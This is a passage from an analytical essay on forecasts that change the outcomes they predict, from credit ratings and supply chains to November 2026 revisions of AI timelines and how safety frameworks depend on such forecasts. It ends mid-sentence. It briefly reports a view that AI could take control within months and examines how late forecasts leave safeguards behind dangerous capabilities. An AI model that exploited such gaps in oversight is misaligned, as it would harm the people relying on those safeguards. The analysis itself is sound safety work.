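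Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in a reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, but pointed out that the original model assumes independent errors. In an example with w = 0.5, private forecasters share an error that also affects one of the central bank's two sources. If that error is twice as large in the bank's source as in the private estimates, the expected squared error is 0.39 when the bank publishes its best estimate and 0.35 when it leaves the source out. If the error is equally large in both, which Svensson considers more sensible, publishing the best estimate reduces the figure to 0.20. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, argue that the case against disclosure is considerably stronger when the central bank can act on the economy as well as make announcements.

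That dispute is about whether to publish, and Svensson did not contest the weighting formula. The formula matters most to anyone affected by the average action of a crowd, such as a company that depends on many lenders. If a hundred people each have a private estimate as precise as the public one, their average choice is most accurate when each gives the public estimate a weight of 1/101, or about 1 percent, because only the private errors cancel across the crowd.

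### Downgrades that make themselves accurate

*Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models a company that pays more interest when its rating falls. The rating agency wants only to rate the company accurately, and the shareholders decide when the company stops paying its debts. A lower rating raises the interest bill, so the shareholders default sooner, which makes the lower rating accurate. This can happen even if no fund has to sell the company's bonds.

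A made-up company shows how it works. Its default risk depends on its interest rate, which depends on its grade.

| Grade | Default risk the grade stands for | Interest rate at that grade | Actual default risk | Actual risk after a small shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | 5% | 4% | 6% |
| 2 | 5–10% | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 10–15% | 7% | 16% | 18% |
| 4 | Over 15% | 8% | 20% | 22% |

Before the shock, either of two grades would be accurate if the agency chose it. At grade 1, the company pays 5 percent interest and has a default risk of 4 percent. At grade 4, it pays 8 percent and has a default risk of 20 percent. The shock then adds two percentage points to the default risk at every interest rate. Grade 1 is no longer accurate, so the agency moves the company to grade 2. The higher interest rate at grade 2 raises the risk to 13 percent, so the agency moves the company to grade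 3. There the risk rises to 18 percent, so the agency moves it to grade 4. If the interest rate had stayed at 5 percent, the company would have lost only one grade and had a default risk of 6 percent.

A sudden cut of several notches therefore doesn't prove that an agency was late. The agency in this example had no lag, and it would have made the same cut if it had foreseen the whole sequence.

An agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the less damaging of two accurate ratings. In one of Manso's numerical examples, expected bankruptcy losses are about 10 percent of the company's assets under the harsher ratings and close to zero under the more lenient ones. Manso suggests that agencies should also care about the borrower's survival, and that a small fee from the borrower, paid until it defaults, would give them a reason to. The mortgage ratings are a warning about such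 fees. Manso accepts that the fees can bias an agency, but relies on them being small compared with the value of the agency's reputation.

The outcome also depends on which rating the loan contract uses. When two agencies compete, only the harsher outcome is possible in the model if the interest rate depends on the lower of their ratings, and only the lenient one if it depends on the higher. Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts in which 22 used the higher rating, 20 the lower and 8 an average.

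The agencies have struggled with this circularity. In 2001 S&P explained why it usually left rating triggers out of its ratings: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". In 2002 Moody's began testing whether companies could survive if their triggers went off. Manso objects that a company can fail such a test and still deserve its high rating. Even so, a lender might want to know that the company is safe only as long as nobody downgrades it. It is unclear how many real companies have more than one accurate rating. The model doesn't show this, and under some assumptions about a company's cash flow it allows only one.

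### When retraining settles down

A bank that uses a statistical model to predict defaults has the same problem each time it retrains the model, because the new data come from loans that it priced with the old one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let D(f) be the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on model f. A model f* is performatively stable if

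f* minimises the expected loss over all models f, for data from D(f*)

In other words, no other model would predict better on the data that f* produces, so a bank that retrains f* gets f* back.

Retraining does not always lead to a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single one if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the distribution of outcomes can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. When a model predicts a single number and the loss is squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that changing the prediction by one point changes the outcome by less than one point.

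Suppose the actual default rate is 4 percent plus half the predicted rate. A bank that first predicts 4 percent observes 6 percent. If it retrains each time to predict the rate it last observed, it then observes 7 percent, then 7.5, and approaches 8. If the actual rate is instead 4 percent plus 1.2 times the predicted rate, the bank observes 8.8 percent, then 14.6, then 21.5, and its predictions rise by more each time instead of settling.

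The stable prediction of 8 percent is exactly right, yet half of those defaults happen only because the bank acts on it. A stable model also may not have the smallest possible error, since another model might change the outcomes in a way that makes them easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model and the model with the smallest error are close together when feedback is weak.

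Threshold rules violate the condition because no finite ε can describe a cliff effect. In the table above, moving from the middle of grade 1 to the middle of grade 2 raises the predicted risk by 5 points but the actual risk by 7. Retraining may still settle down when the condition fails, but it is not guaranteed to.

### Forecasts made from other people's orders

Errors can also grow as they pass along a chain of forecasters. A wholesaler often sees a shop's orders but not its sales, and each order already includes the shop's forecast. Managers at Procter & Gamble noticed that babies used its nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied widely and the company's own orders for materials varied even more. They called this the bullwhip effect.

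Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, showed how it can arise when every manager behaves sensibly. Suppose a fraction q of any rise in sales carries over to the next week, and deliveries take L weeks. The best order is then

order = last week's sales + k × (change in sales), with k = q(1 − q^(L+1))/(1 − q)

With q = 0.5 and L = 3, k is 0.94. If sales rise from 100 to 110, the shop orders 119. It replaces the 110 it sold and adds 9 because it expects higher sales while it waits for the delivery. If the wholesaler and the manufacturer treat the orders they receive as sales and follow the same rule, the wholesaler orders 138 and the manufacturer orders materials for 173. The manufacturer's order therefore rises by 73 when the shop's sales rise by 10. Slower deliveries make the swings larger. With q still at 0.5, the variance of the shop's orders is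 1.75 times that of its sales if deliveries are immediate and 2.8 times if they take three weeks.

In earlier experiments by Sterman, people who played companies in a beer supply chain produced similar swings, which he blamed on their misunderstandings. Lee and colleagues agree that misunderstandings contribute, but training managers won't be enough if sensible managers produce the swings too. In an article for managers, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, they recommend giving every company in the chain the original sales data. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple already required resellers to report how much stock left their warehouses.

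The same article describes a case in which customers anticipated the supplier's decision. When Hewlett-Packard could not make enough LaserJet III printers, it rationed them, and orders surged. If a supplier fills half of every order, a reseller who needs 100 printers has a reason to order 200. Hewlett-Packard could not tell real demand from these inflated orders, and many resellers cancelled orders once the rationing ended. The excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

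Forecasters can create a bullwhip effect without any goods changing hands. A forecaster who treats another's revision as the start of a trend enlarges any error in it, whereas copying the revision would only repeat the error.

### Warnings that people heed

Some forecasts become wrong because people act on them. Suppose engineers warn that each of ten dams has a 40 percent chance of failing within a year. The owners repair all ten, which reduces each dam's risk to 10 percent, and one dam fails. The engineers' average squared error is 0.18. A rival who put the risk at 10 percent would have an error of 0.09 and look like the better forecaster. But if the owners had believed the rival and repaired nothing, about four dams would have failed and the rival's error would have been about 0.33.

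Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example, in which an event happens if and only if its forecast probability is below one half. No forecast is stable, and a forecaster who learns from the latest outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Always forecasting exactly one half prevents the event and gives the smallest squared error, 0.25. A forecast of 1 also prevents the event but gets the worst possible score, 1. Scoring therefore rewards forecasters for giving the weakest warning that still prevents the event.

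A forecast can still be right after people react to it if their response is gradual. Suppose the risk is 80 percent when nobody expects the event, and falls by 0.6 percentage points for every point of forecast risk. A forecast of 50 percent then lowers the risk by 30 points, to 50 percent.

A forecaster can also score well by causing the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape events and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from what happens. In that case, a good score is not evidence that the forecast was useful or that the event would have happened without it.

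Scorers need to know which question the forecaster was answering. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the outcome expected if nobody uses a prediction from the outcome expected if people do. The engineers could likewise give two figures for each dam, 40 percent without repairs and 10 percent with them. After the repairs, a scorer could test only the 10 percent figure. The most serious warnings will seldom be scored, because those are the ones people act on. Scores from unrepaired dams can't fill this gap if the owners left those dams alone because they looked safe. Scorers can recover some evidence by testing earlier steps in the forecast, such as whether inspectors found the cracks that the engineers expected.

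If warnings that people acted on are not scored, bad forecasters also have an excuse, since they can say a predicted disaster didn't happen because people listened. To limit this, forecasters should state in advance which action would reduce the risk and by how much. If the owners had repaired nothing and only one of the ten dams had failed, the engineers could not have used repairs to explain the low number of failures. If each dam had an independent 40 percent risk of failing, the chance of at most one failure would be less than 5 percent.

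## Forecasts of AI capability and their joint revision in November 2026

Over about two weeks in November 2026, several well-known forecasters brought forward their dates for AI that can take over AI research, mostly in response to one report. They had published their earlier numbers and their reasons, so it is easier than usual to judge whether they were reacting to news or correcting estimates that were already out of date.

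### What the forecasts are about

The simplest forecasts concern benchmark scores, such as the share of problems the best model will solve on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Anyone can check these forecasts, but a high score doesn't show how much useful work a model can do.

Other forecasts concern the length of task a model can complete. METR, the evaluator whose safety template appeared in the first section, publishes the best-known measurements. It times people on software tasks, runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold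 increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every 4.7 months.

People who plan safeguards want to know when AI will reach certain capabilities, and the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, forecasts dates for three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that the company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would make it impossible to judge their accuracy.

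Surveys collect such forecasts from AI researchers, and panels collect them from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine the forecasts of anyone who joins. Evaluators like METR mostly measure existing models, and modelling groups use those measurements to forecast when AI will reach particular capabilities.

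### The record up to October 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of AI progress. Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, a panel the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
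|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
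| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they said six months, the right answer was six to 18 months. He calls this a small error, although 18 months is three times their estimate.

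The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* was also too fast overall. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. But even this scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

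This evidence comes from only a few questions. Todd made five formal forecasts. Three outcomes fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. The same advances in AI would tend to raise scores on both of the benchmarks he underestimated. If the errors on his five questions had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the five would give only about as much information as 1.7 independent questions. The survey had over a thousand respondents, but the mathematics result comes from one question with one outcome.

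Scoring the forecasts in October also makes them look more conservative than they may turn out to be. If AI passes a forecast for the end of 2026 early, we know the forecast was too low, but we can't know that a forecast was too high until the year is over. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may still prove too high. This bias can't explain a FrontierMath score almost three times his forecast, but it could explain part of the general pattern.

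Todd attributes his slowness to a change in the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. Forecasts made this way lag when the trend really has changed, because they adjust only partway to the new one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar compromise. In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about 5 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. The next month, Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, though with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model.

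### METR's estimate of acceleration

The November revision began with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

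METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of analysing the data.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

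METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

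Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the information could help other developers. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

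Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Models improve through better software and through larger training runs. If software accounts for a share σ of progress and speeds up by a factor k, then

overall speed-up = (1 − σ) + σk

For this to equal 2, k must be 1 + 1/σ, which is 3 if software accounts for half of progress and 2.5 if it accounts for two-thirds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar range, widened to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of about 12 times in informal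 polls.

### Who moved and who did not

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The day after it appeared, she called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years and wrote that it pointed to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had expected.

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. They added roughly 80 percent of the extra 0.9 to the old rate of 1. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4 percent.

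Kokotajlo had also given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change. Simple extrapolations put the SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among runs of their model in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, the median date was February 2027. The median was later among runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the acceleration in those runs was less steep than in a typical run.

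Others revised their forecasts in the same direction by different amounts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident than before of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an ever faster rate. He reasons that a doubling of progress from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that scarce computing power holds research back, though it could still do so later.

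In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) writes that he was already shortening his timelines when an interview with Paul Christiano gave him further reason to. Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, thought that AI could plausibly take control within six to twelve months, though he stressed how uncertain such dates are. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz's own estimates changed little. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under".

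In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the sceptic Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on real tasks inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of an ordinary work assignment, but weaker evidence against METR's November estimate, which concerned the speed of progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the forecasts implied, which is harder to reconcile with rapid acceleration across the industry.

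Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then drew back. In his explanation of the report, he had assumed that AI made researchers 7 times as fast. He later tested this figure with a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Speeding up labour 7 times multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9. Losing 91 percent of experimental compute would cancel that gain by cutting progress to about a third. Anthropic should therefore be as willing to give up 91 percent of its experimental compute as to give up its best models, and Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and their median answer was 30 percent of compute. In the same model, this implies that labour is sped up only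 about 1.3 times.

He also proposed that faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments contributed to the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth only in training compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) concluded that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this compute is included. With a share of 50 percent, the AI-driven speed-up would be at most 1.45 instead of 1.7. This is a good objection to METR's 80 percent, although the evidence that could settle it may be among the redacted material. OpenAI's survey doesn't show how useful AI is at Anthropic either.

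### News or a late correction?

Mowshowitz argued that the forecasters should have revised their estimates earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that anyone who made a major revision "had previously made a mistake". He later said that many updates felt like "people fixing their failure to update previously".

A big revision doesn't prove an earlier mistake, as the earnings forecasts of 2020 showed. It depends on what forecasters could have known. There had been several public signs:

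- In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research.
- In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, noted that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed.
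- About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's report on its model Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz cites a figure of about 1.7 from another of its model reports.

These signs were weaker than they look in hindsight. By Cotra's square-root rule, doubling researchers' speed makes software progress 1.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so Kwa's lower bound was compatible with his forecast. The later figures came from a company with commercial reasons to describe its models as powerful, so it was reasonable to give them less weight until outsiders had looked at the data.

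The lag also came partly from what Anthropic published. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Outside forecasters had not seen this figure, so they could not use it in their estimates.

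The evidence supports a limited version of Mowshowitz's argument. By October, forecasters had enough public information to expect a speed-up well above the historical rate, and those who waited for METR were late. But they had no public basis for a figure near 2. Unreleased models, private data and an outside group's judgement of both gave them new information.

It was also reasonable to react strongly to a result that had seemed so unlikely. Suppose a forecaster puts 90 percent on a model that gives some result a 4 percent chance, and 10 percent on a faster model that gives it a 40 percent chance. If the result occurs, the faster model becomes slightly more likely than the original, at 53 percent. But this calculation treats the result as certain. If the true acceleration were 1.4, with 80 percent of it due to AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.32, close to what Greenblatt had expected.

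The AI Futures Project's own history shows whether its forecasts had been lagging steadily.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | – |
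| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

All three revisions in 2026 brought the dates forward. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have moved in the same direction one time in four, so the shared direction alone proves little. The forecasters also share a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

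Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved by about a year and a half in April and by about seven months in August. If he had kept updating at a constant rate and received no further news, it would have moved by only about three months in November. Instead, his date for a SAR moved by at least a year. A steady lag could explain the first two revisions but not the third, which required either news or a sudden rise in his updating rate. Waiting for quarterly updates may have contributed to the jump.

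The forecasters had also revised towards later dates. The April forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which pointed to later dates. By July the forecasters had more data and put the pace at about 75 percent. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) likewise counted the absence of large jumps against his fastest case, even though METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days instead of the historical 210. These episodes make a permanent bias towards late dates less likely. They fit better with forecasters who took a slower stretch of 2025 as a guide to 2026 and then had to move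 their dates earlier again.

Some forecasters may now have revised their estimates too far. Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and even Mowshowitz worried that some were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Like the economic forecasters described earlier, AI forecasters may have been too slow as a group in October and too confident individually in November.

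### One evaluator behind many forecasts

METR's data were important to AI forecasts long before November. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. They revised their forecasts in April partly because METR's new version of the measurement showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, named the time horizon his favourite single benchmark. Greenblatt used it to judge progress in 2025, and Cotra based her January forecast on it.

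A flaw in this measurement therefore becomes an error shared by the forecasts that rely on it. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that people were drawing large conclusions from a range in which the original set had only 14 tasks. With 14 tasks and a true success rate of 50 percent, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by 13 percentage points. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that the tasks were unrealistic and that METR had timed a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. It took the chart's popularity as a sign that flawed research easily wins over experts.

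The AI Futures Project tried to reduce its dependence on METR. In August it added forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The authors found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the methods were not fully independent. In its simplest form, the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo started from an uplift of 2, with an Automated Coder at 20 and a doubling time of 5 months:

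log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) × 5 = 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. Kokotajlo used a METR study for the lowest plausible starting value, though METR (2026) itself described the study as only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds up developers. He also considered a private estimate from Greenblatt. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose 5, partly out of deference to his colleagues Lifland and Greenblatt. With 3.5 months, the formula gives November 2027, six months earlier.

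The November forecasts overlapped even more. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Tadepalli used Greenblatt's model to argue against their conclusions. METR worked with Anthropic's data and index, so its analysis was independent but the measurements were not.

Nobody has measured how closely these forecasters' errors are correlated. If the correlation were 0.8, as it is for professional forecasts of US economic growth, the AI Futures team, Cotra, Davidson, Häggström, Christiano and Patel would together be as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters (6/(1 + 5 × 0.8)). It still makes sense for each of them to use the best available data, since a forecaster who ignored METR to stay independent would probably be less accurate. For someone who relies on their forecasts, task data from OpenAI and Google would add more information than another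 forecast based on METR's report. Revenue is also fairly independent of METR, but it measures what customers pay for, not how close AI is to automating research.

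## AI safety frameworks that depend on forecasts

A late forecast of AI progress can do direct harm when a developer's precautions depend on it. Developers have included such precautions in their frontier safety frameworks, sometimes in clauses that don't mention forecasting.

A framework's basic form is an if-then rule. If a model reaches a dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023, explains that the rule was meant to create urgency. A company that has publicly said that training a model with ability X is unsafe without safeguard Y has a strong reason to finish Y in time.

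Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had already put the stronger safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy also contained a commitment to pause.

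Anthropic loosened this link when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and makes no unconditional promise to do the latter alone. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The change softens the cliff effect described earlier for credit ratings, because crossing a threshold no longer forces the company to stop, but it also gives less protection when the danger is real.

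### Where forecasts enter

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 have the same basic form. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, and while it is still developing a model with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels". The three documents differ in how much they rely on forecasts.

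| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer reassesses risk | Every 3–6 months, and sooner for a significantly riskier model | Before it releases a new frontier model | Often enough to get an alert before a model reaches a critical level |
| When AI has sped up AI research too much | Progress is twice as fast as before, or Anthropic expects it to be | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months, or an AI agent outperforms human research scientists | AI has already made progress substantially faster than in the past |
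| How other developers matter | Anthropic's duties depend on what competitors have or will soon have | OpenAI may adjust its requirements after another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar rules |

A test result has to stay valid until the next test, so the developer needs a rough estimate of how far its models will advance in between. Google DeepMind therefore sets an alert threshold below the critical level. A model that reaches the threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or lower the threshold, but it has to notice the change first.

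Anthropic began with a fixed sixfold buffer. It dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. It then tested comprehensively whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms.

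A testing schedule based on effective compute adjusts itself when progress speeds up, unlike one based on the calendar. Anthropic uses an illustrative growth rate of 9 times a year for effective compute. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, and at double the rate it takes 3.8, so tests triggered by a fourfold increase come twice as often. Under the present policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In six months, effective compute grows threefold at the illustrative rate and ninefold at double the rate. A fixed schedule that was frequent enough last year may therefore allow much more growth between reports this year.

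The current policy partly makes up for this. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, it must publish a new analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated research or high-stakes misalignment. The 30 days start when the company makes that judgement, not when the model first poses the risk.

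Developers also use forecasts to decide when to start building safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology, and described how it was preparing. In its policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, which it calls "moonshot R&D", for the stage when AI automates research. In April 2026, it announced that it had already launched those projects.

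The most unusual clauses concern competitors. One applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor "will soon develop" one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development as needed until it can. Another applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match its competitors' safety measures, with delays if necessary.

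Both clauses are easier to satisfy when forecasters expect slow progress. If they suddenly conclude that several companies are less than a year from a highly capable model, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The other clause then also requires strong evidence about each of a larger number of companies. A joint revision towards earlier dates can therefore release Anthropic from a duty to delay just as the danger comes closer. This may be intended, since it follows from Anthropic's view that pausing alone may not make the world safer. Anthropic also states that it would strongly consider a pause in cases that these clauses don't cover.

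OpenAI's clause is less sensitive to forecasts because it depends on something a competitor has already done. Outsiders can see that a model has been released, although they may find its safeguards hard to assess. Predicting what competitors will soon have is much harder, because the evidence is largely unreleased models that only their developers can examine.

### Four and a half months late

If a developer forecasts that its models will gain a dangerous ability in 12 months, and safeguards take 9 months to build, the developer seems to have 3 months to spare.

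But the forecast lags by 3 months, so only 9 months remain at the old pace. The pace of progress has also just doubled, so 9 months' worth of progress now takes 4.5. Even if the developer starts work today, the safeguards will arrive 4.5 months after the ability does. If it first waits the 3 months it thought it could spare, they will arrive 7.5 months late.

With F for the forecast, L for its lag, T for the lead time and k for the new pace relative to the old one, the delay is

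months late = T − (F − L)/k = 9 − (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5

The lag alone would have used up the spare time, so the safeguards would have been ready on the day the developer needed them. The doubling alone would have made them 3 months late. If the pace doubled 3 months ago, when the forecast was last accurate, instead of today, the models have already made 6 months' worth of the forecast progress. The remaining 6 months' worth will take only 3 months, and the safeguards will be 6 months late.

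The example treats the lead time as fixed, but AI that speeds up research may also speed up work on safeguards. If AI halved the lead time to 4.5 months, the safeguards would arrive exactly on time. Such a speedup is plausible for software that detects misuse, which developers can write and test with the help of the same models. It is less plausible for security work that requires new hardware, new staff or agreements with suppliers.

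The developer can also hold the model back, so that the 4.5 months delay its product instead of leaving a period without protection. The old if-then rule with a commitment to pause worked this way, which made it safer against bad forecasts but more expensive to follow. A late forecast matters more when a policy lets the company decide whether to pause.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to apply a forecast clause to a real company. There are two ways to cross it. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

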